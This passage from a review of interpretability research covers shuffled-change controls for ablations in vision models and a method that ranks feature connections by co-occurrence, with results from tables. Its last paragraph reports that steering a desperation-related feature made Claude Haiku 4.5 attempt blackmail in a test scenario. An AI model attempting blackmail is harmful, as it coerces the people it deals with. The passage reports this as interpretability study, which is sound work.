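|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 points | 0.19 points | 0.20 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 points | 1.25 points | 0.24 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 points | 8.75 points | 0.91 |

In MambaVision-T, the shuffled changes lowered accuracy almost exactly as much as the real ablations did. The location of the change mattered more. Changes of about the same relative size lowered accuracy by 0.58 points in one block and 0.08 points in another. Ranking blocks by ablation damage would therefore mostly rank how sensitive the network is to changes at each position.

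The attention blocks evidently carry useful information that other blocks can replace when only one is missing. Removing all the attention blocks together reduced performance by 20.6 points, compared with 7.8 for shuffled changes of the same size. Even when an ablation and a shuffled change do equal damage, the causes can differ, because an ablation removes information and a shuffled change mostly adds noise.

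The shuffled change may be off-distribution too, because it can put large values where the network normally has small ones. In DeiT-Small's first layer, it caused a drop of 10.1 points, while the real ablation caused a drop of only 1.4. Kousar and Zia therefore repeated the test with random sign flips, which leave each entry's magnitude unchanged. In MambaVision-T, the two controls gave consistent results. A single shuffle isn't enough, though. For one block in Swin-T, the first shuffle gave a content effect of 1.65 points, but the average over ten shuffles was 0.32.

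### Connections between features that occur together

A feature can have a strong connection to another feature that is never active at the same time. The connection has no effect on normal text, but it may have one when someone steers the model. To account for this, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) ranks a feature's connections after weighting each one by how often the two features occur together.

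As a simplified example, suppose a feature connects to feature X with strength 10 and to feature Y with strength 2. It is active together with X on 0.1% of tokens and with Y on 20%. Multiplying each strength by how often the two features are active together gives 0.01 for X and 0.4 for Y, so Y now ranks far above X.

The Anthropic researchers used the ranking to tell similar features apart. When asked for the colour of grass, their model activates two features that both respond to the word "green". Suppressing the first changes the answer from green to red, but suppressing the second has no effect. The first feature's weighted connections lead to features for naming colours, while the second's lead to features for the numerical colour codes that web pages use. The researchers therefore tried asking for the code for green, and suppressing the second feature changed the answer to the code for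 blue.

They then made ten groups of three to five similar features, only one of which changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 had to guess which one. On their scale, 0 is perfect and random guessing would average 0.5:

| Information about each feature | Score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its weighted connections | 0.381 |
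| All three | 0.355 |

The usual descriptions were barely better than guessing, and the connections helped modestly. With only ten groups, the exact scores are uncertain, and Anthropic asks readers to treat the work as preliminary. The comparison also has no condition with unweighted connections, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the weighting.

The same method picked out one feature among several related to desperation, because its connections led to acting on desperation and not just describing it. Steering with that feature made Claude Haiku 4.5 attempt blackmail in a test scenario, while steering with the other candidates did not. In all these tests, the correct answer was the feature that changed behaviour under steering, so the rankings can help predict what steering will do. Confirming that a feature has the same role without steering would take a different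 experiment.
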